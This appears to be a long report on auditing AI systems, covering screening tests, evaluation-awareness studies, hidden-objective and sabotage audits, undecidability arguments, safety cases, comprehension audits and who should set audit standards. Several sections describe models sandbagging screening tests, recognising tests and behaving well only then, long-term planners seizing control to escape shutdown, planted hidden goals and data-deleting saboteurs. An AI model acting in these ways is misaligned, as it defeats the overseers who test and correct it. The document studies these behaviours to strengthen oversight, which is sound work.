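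Computation, spending, and the kind of training data could determine which models are screened. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting regulators with technical knowledge grant quick exemptions, which would help a university whose large model could do little harm. A model might deliberately do badly on the screening test, so testers would need enough access to look for this. A developer that refused to provide it should go straight to a full audit, so that it can't save money by withholding access.

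## Could an audit cover a future general intelligence?

A screening test is useful only if a system's behaviour during the test predicts its behaviour afterwards. Some researchers expect that this will no longer be true of highly capable systems. Others think auditors could turn to mathematical proof and much closer inspection, or examine the people who build the systems. Still others doubt that general intelligence is a useful category to plan for. Nobody has yet built a system that meets the strict definition, so the evidence comes from mathematics and experiments on current models.

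### Agents that nobody can safely test

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that tests are unlikely to reveal the dangers of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. Such an agent chooses between plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. For example, it might run a company and judge every decision by its effect on profits ten years later.

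Developers often train agents by rewarding them for good results. Cohen and colleagues reason that if people might one day withhold the reward, a capable enough agent has a strong incentive to take control away from them. Other agents that plan over the long term have a similar incentive, because people could stop them from reaching their goals by switching them off.

An auditor can test whether such an agent would escape human control by giving it either a real chance to escape or a simulated one. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, points out that the real test would itself give the agent an opportunity to escape. If the agent recognises a simulation, its good behaviour shows only that it knew what the testers wanted.

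In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, Cohen accepted that simulations would work for a while. But he thought even hundreds of papers reporting success with weaker agents would be irrelevant to the first agent able to recognise a test. He and his co-authors would therefore ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

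The argument holds only if the agent can escape and has a goal that makes escaping worthwhile. Cohen accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless, but says nobody knows how to build one reliably. He thinks systems that only imitate people are much safer, and in the interview he described chatbots as mainly imitators with some weak reinforcement learning added. Developers have relied more heavily on reinforcement learning since then, so the best current models are closer to the systems he worries about.

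Even if the argument is right, auditors would still have work to do. The argument concerns what they can learn from an agent's behaviour, but training records and a model's internal workings offer other evidence. A ban would also need inspectors to check developers' training runs for forbidden agents, which would be an audit of the company and its current activity. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both this paper and the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for company-wide audits, and the two positions are consistent.

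### How well models recognise tests

Cohen's dilemma is a practical problem only if models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test or from real use. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because wording that works well with one model can make another appear to be guessing.

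A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the model rated every test as more test-like than every real record. The lowest score was 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the highest was 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Given one test and one real record, Opus 4.6 would pick out the test about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. An earlier study (Needham and others, 2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, but it used different records, so the two sets of scores do not show a trend.

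Every model that Li and colleagues checked rated sessions written by Claude models as more like real use than sessions written by GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model that wrote a session, which has nothing to do with testing, explained about 11% of the variation in the answers. The researchers corrected for some of this.

The study also measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. It did not measure whether they bring up the possibility unprompted or act on their conclusions. Some models do bring it up unprompted. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one kind of safety test. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

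A model may detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models. In all six, a simple classifier could use that activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. An auditor who reads only a model's written reasoning could therefore underestimate how often it detects a test.

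A clean result could be much weaker evidence of safety even if the system recognised only some of the tests. Suppose a system would do something harmful in 1% of real tasks but never in a test it recognised, and that it recognised nine tests in ten. Only about 30 of 300 tests would be informative. The auditor would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures, compared with 5% if the system recognised none of the tests. The auditor could make up for this by running 3,000 tests, but would have to know the recognition rate to choose that number.

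Auditors can use the same measurements to choose better tests. The software that Li and colleagues released also scores how easily models recognise each benchmark. An auditor could publish that score beside the test result, or drop the tests that models recognise most easily. This would help with today's models, which still make mistakes, but it would not address Cohen's worry about a system that almost never makes them.

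### Searching for planted objectives

Researchers can also test audits by training a model to have a hidden objective or bad habit, then asking auditors who don't know what it is to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in a 2025 exercise by Marks and others. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and nobody can repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

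AI auditors can repeat an investigation as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigated a model with a hidden objective, using tools to converse with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so the rate could be lower on an unfamiliar one.

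Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two others to train the models not to admit it, producing 56 models, one for each combination. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

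The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

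These results complicate the case for white-box access, since the three best tools worked only with the models' inputs and outputs. Tools that examined internal activity improved the investigator's performance on some models and worsened it on others. But in another exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. An auditor would benefit from both kinds of access.

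In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher then had two hours to classify the five models and got them all right. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time.

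The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when it combined the results. An audit standard could deal with this failure by requiring a person to read the most worrying conversations. The experiment is weak evidence about harder cases, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

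In all these studies, researchers planted the behaviours deliberately, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make them easier to find than problems that emerge during ordinary training. Every model in their test also had a planted behaviour, so the test measured missed problems but not false alarms. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A stronger investigator would probably do better, but the models it examines will be stronger too.

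An unsuccessful search is therefore only limited evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and uses a method that finds 58% of such objectives and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing would reduce that chance to about 4.5%. If the method found only 22%, the chance would still be about 8%.

### What mathematics can and cannot prove

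A proof would avoid the problem of sampling because it covers every case, including those no auditor thought to test. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that proof cannot guarantee the safety of a superintelligent machine. They start from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can decide this for every program and input.

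No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would harm people, because such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would show whether T stops.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that works on every program, and an auditor needs to check only one. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a pessimistic survey by Roman Yampolskiy, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary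 programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. They also think that formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets a specification, suits only restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that an AI does not need to run them to solve human problems. CSER is right in principle, but today's agents are useful partly because they write and run their own code, and developers would be reluctant to give that up.

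Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might, at best, make the checker's error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. This is their most important point for auditors, because it means the theorem rules out only a guarantee. No competent auditor would offer one, since even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show that developers could prove a system has a desired property by building it only from components proven to have that property, combined in ways that preserve it. They also point out that a neural network with a fixed amount of computation always stops, so someone could in principle check its answer to every possible input. In practice, there are far too many inputs to check. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens.

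A less demanding method is to add a judging function that examines each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The combined system's output then always meets the function's standard. Melo and colleagues call writing this function the main practical difficulty. It is the same problem as finding suitable criteria for an audit, expressed mathematically. Agents are even harder to cover, because the guarantee applies to each output separately and a series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result.

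Systems that rewrite themselves raise another difficulty. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a fixed system might be certified at a single moment. But he argues that no general procedure can determine whether the certificate will still be valid after the system next modifies itself. He says only a system that has stopped changing could keep its certificate, and he classifies such systems as narrow. By that definition, a chatbot with fixed parameters would be narrow however many subjects it could discuss.

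This result is also about every possible system and modification. An auditor could still examine each new version before anyone used it, or a developer could allow only a restricted class of changes that it had proved safe. A certificate should therefore expire when the system changes, as it should for today's models.

Formal verification is useful evidence for claims with an exact specification, such as the claim that a program never writes outside its allotted memory. The claim that a system will not harm people has no such specification. A proof about the software that runs a model also would not establish what the model might do with that software.

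### Safety cases and continuous verification

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, a developer could combine several in a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants and railways already use safety cases. They state an overall claim, divide it into smaller claims and support each with evidence, and a reviewer looks for gaps. A developer might argue that its system lacks the ability to cause a disaster, or that it has the ability but would not use it.

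Claims that a system lacks an ability are easier to audit, but they become harder to defend as systems improve. A general intelligence would by definition have many of the abilities in question, so its developer would have to argue about what the system would choose to do. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the primary evidence for safety cases across the industry. A safety case that depends on evaluations is weaker if the system recognises when it is being evaluated.

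Small doubts also add up. If a safety case needs five independent claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident of each, the reviewer should be only 77% confident of the whole. The developer may have overlooked a way for things to go wrong, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bodkin and colleagues note that researchers have proposed a structure for arguing that a powerful and possibly misaligned model is safe to deploy, but that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

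Continuous verification, the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, would help catch a deceptive company, but it is not yet feasible. Auditors could use its inspections and logs to check what a company did with its chips, but not what goals a model has. A deceptive company also becomes harder to distinguish from a deceptive model as AI takes over more of a developer's work, because auditors then depend on records that the model helped produce.

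### Auditing the people who approve the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors examine how well a developer's staff understand their own research. People who approve work they don't understand provide little oversight, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

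Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which auditors choose a contribution, such as a new training method or the conclusions of an experiment. A contribution might include the work of hundreds of AI agents, but the people who directed that work and accepted the results answer for all of it. Auditors would choose some contributions at random and others because they were important or showed signs of hasty review.

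The auditors first study the code, results and records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so staff have no time to learn what they should have known when they approved the work. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the software's behavior and the research process, and to know the results well. It doesn't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what experts in the field understand. Different people can answer different questions, as long as each important aspect has someone who can answer questions about it.

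A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail, and one critical gap is enough to fail it. The company must then pause the work and the release of anything that depends on it, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If the meeting doesn't happen in the time allowed, the same restrictions apply until it does. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release systems and have to withdraw the affected ones. Teams could appeal to a review board, and managers could not punish individuals for a bad result.

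A modest number of audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance, so they would have to rely more on warning signs.

Comprehension audits meet the three preconditions better than any test of a future system, because the staff, their work and the records already exist. The criteria are the least developed part. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the grading scheme, and two auditors might disagree about what counts as a critical gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, but neither has promised to let them test what staff understand.

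The evidence that understanding is declining is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects and counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By mid-2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers may have paid less attention, but people may also have submitted longer and simpler changes.

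Passing the audit would not settle the largest question, which is what goals the resulting model has, because a team could understand all its training code without knowing them. The audits would have the most effect if AI research outgrew human understanding, because teams would then keep failing and releases would stop. Bodkin and colleagues want human oversight to remain compulsory until somebody produces a strong safety case for doing without it. A company racing its rivals would be tempted to lower the standard instead, so they see compulsory audits by auditors the company did not choose as the strongest protection.

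### Is general intelligence the wrong category?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also argue against judging safety from a model alone, doubt that a special category of AI is coming. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. They distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, which is its ability to change the world. Because people decide how much power to give a system, Narayanan and Kapoor think policy should concentrate on how people use and oversee AI.

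Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would create single points of failure. Resilience means being able to limit harm and recover from it. A hospital, for example, could make sure its staff can still work safely when an AI system fails.

In reply to Cohen's dilemma, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations seldom hand important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable in less important ones, and that systems build this record in real work rather than in tests. They treat deception by models as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

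The experiments support this view only in part. AI auditors found many planted behaviours, and a person working with one of them identified all three saboteurs. But newer models were better at recognising tests, and most tools were no help with the hardest planted behaviours. Slow adoption is also a poor safeguard inside AI companies, which handed most of their coding to AI within a few years. A model used there can influence its successors long before a bank or hospital would trust it with anything important.

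Both sides could support audits of particular uses. An auditor can already check whether a hospital has a working plan for an AI failure, and the plan would be worth having whichever side is right about general intelligence. The sides disagree about whether such measures would be enough. The answer depends largely on whether a system that behaves well in low-stakes work will also do so when the stakes are far higher, and experiments on current models cannot settle this for much more capable ones.

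### Writing a standard before the system exists

An audit first needs a definable subject, which a future general intelligence lacks. That problem would ease once a developer built one, because an auditor could then examine a particular version. However, a system that kept modifying itself might need a new audit every few days.

Criteria would be the next obstacle, but regulators could choose them. They might decide, for instance, that a system may seriously disobey its operators in no more than one task in a million, and define what counts as serious. By the rule of three, showing this would take three million trials without a failure, and even that might not be enough if the system could recognise the trials. Because regulators cannot create evidence by writing a rule, evidence may in the long run be the hardest of the three preconditions to meet.

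A standard written now can still apply to a system built later, just as building codes apply to buildings that nobody has designed yet. But the people who write those codes know how steel and concrete behave under load, and nobody has comparable knowledge of future AI. People writing an audit standard today can therefore be more confident about which procedures to require than about which results should count as a pass. The standard could require auditors to examine training records and each new version before internal use begins, to measure how easily the system recognises their tests, and to state plainly when they cannot reach a conclusion.

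The law would have to decide what happens when auditors cannot reach a conclusion, since a rule for auditors cannot stop a developer from using its system. A legislature could treat an inconclusive audit as a reason to refuse permission. The ban Cohen and colleagues propose would have much the same effect. It is better to settle this beforehand, because a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a system will be tempted to accept weak evidence.

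Such a rule could also keep a safe and useful system off the market for years because nobody knew how to prove it was safe. Developers could dispute whether a system counted as general intelligence, so the rule would need a more specific trigger, such as the ability to carry out month-long plans without supervision. Auditors could start measuring that ability in current models.

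## Who should set the standards, and should one set cover every kind of AI?

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to write the rules for AI audits and revise them as the technology changes. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people harmed by AI systems, would take part. The board's guidance would cover everything from a design tool for dental implants to the management of a frontier developer. The main alternatives are regulators for each industry, formal standards bodies such as ISO, government inspectors, and private firms licensed by the government.

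### Why fixed standards age

Manheim and colleagues think a standard written today is unlikely to be good enough in a year, partly because AI systems change. OpenAI kept replacing the model behind ChatGPT, let other companies connect their software to its models, and let customers train customised versions. A standard written for the original chat window would not cover how to check a customised version.

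Larger models can also gain unplanned abilities. Image generators, for example, got better at putting readable words into pictures, so auditors who used to check them only for biased images now also have to check for biased language.

People also find new ways to use and misuse a model, and the technology around it changes. Manheim and colleagues give the example of a model that can write software but is no help to a bioterrorist. If someone later releases better tools for biological design, the same model might become dangerous because it can operate them. An auditor who only repeated the earlier test would get the same reassuring result and miss the new danger.

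Another problem with fixed tests is that developers may see them in advance. The research organisation Epoch AI produced a set of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath, and OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. Manheim and colleagues point out that such access can spoil a test even if the developer never trains a model on the questions, because the developer could try several versions of a model and release the one that happened to score best.

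These are good reasons to keep revising tests of general-purpose models, but other parts of an audit standard go out of date more slowly. ISAE 3000 has lasted since 2013 because it covers how auditors collect evidence and report, whatever the subject. The four-fifths rule for hiring dates from 1978, and auditors of hiring tools still use it. American banks relied on the same guidance about their models for 15 years. A permanent board would therefore have much more to do for general-purpose and future systems than for narrow ones.

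Frequent revision also makes results harder to compare. If a model passes 95% of the tests in 2027 and its successor passes 90% of harder tests in 2028, a customer can't tell which is safer. The board could deal with this by having auditors run both the old and new tests for a year.

### Principles and rules

Manheim and colleagues prefer standards based on principles rather than specific rules. A rule might require a developer to announce whether it used a particular safety method. The developer could comply with one sentence, even if the method was obsolete. A principle of transparency would require the developer to explain what it did to make the model safe, including any methods invented after the board wrote the standard.

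They also warn that limits tend to become targets. If a rule allows a 5% error rate and reducing errors costs money, a developer with a 1% rate has a reason to cut its spending until the rate is close to 5%.

American accounting rules, for example, once let a company keep certain entities off its balance sheet if outside investors supplied at least 3% of their capital. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, designed entities around that figure and used them to keep large debts out of its accounts. A principle that a company must report the debts it is really responsible for would have been harder to get around.

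But principles make it harder for two auditors to reach the same conclusion, and ISAE 3000 requires criteria that give reasonably consistent results. New York's auditors calculated impact ratios in different ways even though the city gave them a formula. They would probably have disagreed far more if the city had only told them to check that hiring tools were fair. The research that Manheim and colleagues cite in favour of principles is about accounting standards, so it is only indirect evidence about AI audits.

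They accept that standards will inevitably combine lasting principles with rules that put those principles into practice and that a board can change. For instance, a principle might require auditors to find out whether a model's safeguards withstand a determined attacker. A rule for 2027 might require at least 200 hours of attacks by experienced testers, and the board could raise that minimum for 2028 if attackers had better tools.

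A standard with a pass mark also needs a rule about retests. If a system passes by failing no more than five of 100 trials, one with a true failure rate of 5.5% would pass about 53% of the time. If its developer could submit three versions with that same failure rate and not disclose the failed attempts, the chance that at least one would pass rises to 89%. Manheim and colleagues propose that auditors report safety failures even when the developer fixed them before release, which would let readers see any failed attempts.

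### What the model bodies do

The proposal for a board draws on accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines. In each field, Manheim and colleagues write, an independent body makes sure that standards are more than common industry practice. Their earlier draft names some of these bodies, including the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But these three do different jobs, and none of them mainly writes rules for auditors.

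| Body | Rules for the industry | Rules for outside auditors | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASB (US) and IASB (international) | Accounting rules for companies | None | None |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (US) | None | Rules for audits of listed companies | Inspects audit firms |
| IAASB (international) | None | Auditing and assurance standards | None |
| Federal Aviation Administration (US) | Rules for aircraft and airlines | Rules for people who approve designs on its behalf | Inspects manufacturers and airlines |
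| IAEA (international) | Nuclear safety standards, mostly voluntary for countries | None | Checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons |
| FDA (US) | Rules for medicines and devices | Mostly uses its own inspectors | Inspects factories |

Financial auditors' duty to report misrepresentation comes from securities law and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the United States, and from the IAASB's standards in many other countries. Manheim and colleagues instead attribute it to FASB and the IASB. Financial auditors are also less strict than the proposal suggests. They normally tell managers about errors and ask them to correct the accounts. If they do, the public usually sees only the corrected accounts and a clean opinion.

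Requiring auditors to publish every safety failure would therefore go beyond financial practice. This makes sense for AI because a model trained to stop one dangerous behaviour may keep the underlying ability, whereas correcting a figure in financial accounts removes the error.

The PCAOB is the best model for the proposed board because it oversees auditors as well as writing rules for them. Until 2002 American accountants largely supervised themselves. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, so a harsh report would have put both fees at risk. Congress then created the PCAOB, which can inspect audit firms, fine them and ban them from auditing listed companies. A compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers funds it, so it does not depend on any single company's goodwill.

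Its inspections show why oversight matters. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support some part of its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But AI auditors lack both the experience and the detailed standards that these firms had.

Manheim and colleagues leave a coalition of developers, auditors, regulators and international agencies to decide the board's funding and powers, including whether it should accredit auditors, oversee some tests itself or only publish standards. These choices matter more than the wording of any standard. One New York auditor tested a hiring tool with made-up scores, and a better-written rule would not have stopped that unless somebody checked the auditor's work.

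Developers would have seats on the coalition that designs their oversight. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that a board wouldn't by itself prevent industry from capturing the standards. A board might not be permanent, either. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and move its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the Senate dropped the plan.

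### Sector regulators and formal standards bodies

Regulators that already supervise an industry are well placed to write rules for narrow models in that industry. Bank examiners know how to compare credit scores with later defaults, and the FDA knows how to judge evidence from patients. Their rules can also cover a general-purpose model when a company uses it for one regulated purpose. Manheim and colleagues object that rules in fields such as medicine and policing usually assume a human professional with intentions and expert judgement. A medical board has no power over a chatbot similar to its power to suspend a doctor who gives reckless advice.

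These regulators can easily miss general-purpose models. The FDA's authority depends on intended use, and American bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance. A chatbot could give someone medical, legal and financial advice in a single conversation without any regulator taking responsibility for it. If the regulators in all three fields did, the developer might face three auditors asking for the same access and three incompatible rules about storing the conversation.

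Future systems would be even harder to cover through sector regulators. A developer might use a very capable model only for its own AI research. The model would then serve no patients or borrowers, so health and financial regulators might not notice it.

Formal standards bodies such as ISO and Europe's CEN-CENELEC work across industries and borders, bringing together experts, many of them from companies, to agree on a text. Manheim and colleagues note that businesses often write ISO standards into contracts and that regulators may later adopt them, so a voluntary standard can become a requirement in practice. International standards would also reduce duplication. Inconsistent national rules for medicines have raised costs, and poorer countries have suffered most.

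This process suits narrow models and management systems, where good practice changes slowly, but it is too slow for tests of frontier models. Europe's first harmonised standard under the AI Act came more than a year after the original deadline, and ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. On that schedule, a chatbot test last reviewed in December 2021, before ChatGPT's release, would not be due for review until December 2026. For a future general intelligence, these bodies could usefully agree on definitions and record-keeping, but a committee can't reach a well-founded consensus on a pass mark when nobody knows what evidence would be enough.

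ISO also sells most of its standards. Under ISAE 3000, the people who rely on an audit must have access to its criteria. A job applicant might have to buy the standard to find out what an auditor had checked.

### Government inspectors

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to decide which parts of an advanced AI audit governments should do themselves. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, because the risks are large, the information is sensitive, and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors could run black-box tests and review a developer's governance and security under public oversight.

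The division makes sense for general-purpose models. An auditor may need classified knowledge to judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work, and a government can't share that knowledge with a private firm. The case is stronger for future systems, because a government can demand access by law and order a developer to stop a training run. Stein and colleagues were writing about advanced AI, so other auditors would still handle hiring tools and credit scores, whose audits don't require specialists in chemical weapons.

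Governments have conflicts of interest too. They buy AI for their armed forces and want their own country's companies to lead, so they might prefer not to publish a bad audit result. Their inspectors also have no authority abroad, so American officials could not enter a Chinese developer's offices without an agreement between the two countries.

Staff shortages can also undermine public inspection. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised the agency for leaving too much of the assessment of a new flight-control system to Boeing. A public AI auditor that couldn't recruit enough specialists might come to depend on developers in the same way.

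### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed another arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for customers and choose their own methods. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

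Competition could produce better tests faster than a committee would. A private regulator that found a cheap way to detect dangerous abilities could win customers from its rivals, and could pay specialists more than a government can. Several bills in Congress draw on similar ideas. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* has provisions on independent verification, and the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers for the largest developers.

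The scheme works best where the government can measure outcomes. For self-driving cars, it can count injuries per million miles and compare one private regulator's customers with another's. For a general-purpose model, it would have to choose which of many outcomes to count. For a future general intelligence, the outcome that matters most might be a disaster that has never happened. In that case, the government couldn't tell from a private regulator's perfect record whether its methods were good or it had been lucky.

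Companies might also look for the most lenient regulator. If five private regulators each had an independent 10% chance of approving an unsafe model, a developer that applied to all five would have a 41% chance of at least one approval. The government could prevent this by assigning a regulator to each company, or it could at least make companies disclose every rejection. Assigning regulators would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, so disclosure is the better first step.

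### The White House Accord

The six companies that are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 first promised to do so in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September. The commitments concern frontier models, as Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They do not cover a small company's hiring tool or frontier models from developers that did not sign. The accord's name suggests very broad coverage because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

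The companies promised internal controls, staff to deal with the risks they find, outside assessments of whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the findings. The controls are supposed to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, among other things. An outside auditor would therefore examine the company's controls, which is broader than testing one product. But the controls could work as written and still be too weak, as can also happen at a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

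The accord leaves independence almost entirely to the companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them, and two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

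The criteria are unfinished too. Each company is due to announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January. Stan reports that the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January as well. A committee that met then might be reviewing compliance with standards that were only days old and that no auditor had tested. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor hired in December could help plan the work, but would need suitable criteria before accepting the engagement.

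If each company writes its own minimum standards, clean audit reports on different companies will not be comparable. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) made a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, arguing that its requirements, including third-party audits, rested on unstated prerequisites. The six companies could avoid the problem by agreeing on one published set of criteria before the audits begin.

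Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of business relationships, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work. She is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if such rules became compulsory. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless competitors who undercut them. That is also a commercial interest, but customers would benefit too, because they usually can't tell how careful an audit is.

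The audit firms' criticism is sound, since New York's experience and the ISO rules for certifiers both show the same problems. But their remedy needs more care, because a rule that only accredited firms may audit frontier developers could exclude METR, which has far more experience testing frontier models than most audit firms. Desai herself argues that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, that assurance firms understand controls and evidence, and that neither kind of expertise qualifies someone to assess everything. A rule could require an audit team to have both kinds of expertise without requiring them to come from one firm.

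One service already on the market combines a lasting procedure with frequently updated tests. Desai describes it as a joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, a start-up that certifies AI agents. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of the company's AI agents that auditors repeat every quarter.

Supporters of the accord see it as a beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Voluntary promises can also take effect sooner than a law. The Illinois audits, for example, do not begin until 2028.

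But the government has announced no way to enforce the promises. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026) summed up part of its message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies could make the accord more convincing at little cost by publishing each auditor's name, fee, business ties, scope and criteria. Readers could then see which companies had arranged a serious audit, even without enforcement.

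### Are there enough auditors?

Brundage and colleagues say that successful frontier audits require, among other things, credible oversight of auditors and rapid growth in their numbers. They estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations in January 2026, so a standard covering many kinds of AI could leave too few auditors for the work.

METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. If 300 people each spent 45 weeks a year on assessments of that size, they could complete about 480 a year. That would be more than enough for the leading developers, even if a full company audit took several times as much work.

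A group of 300 auditors would not be enough to cover every important use of AI. If a law covered 20,000 uses in hiring, lending and medicine, and each needed two weeks of one auditor's time a year, the audits would take 40,000 weeks of work, about three times what those 300 people could do. A standard that covered every kind of AI would therefore have to let different people audit different things.

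Many of those people already exist. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 1.5 million accountants and auditors, and banks, hospitals and security firms employ many other specialists who check systems and records. They could calculate selection rates or confirm that a company followed its procedures with some training, but few could judge whether a frontier model was deliberately doing badly on a test.

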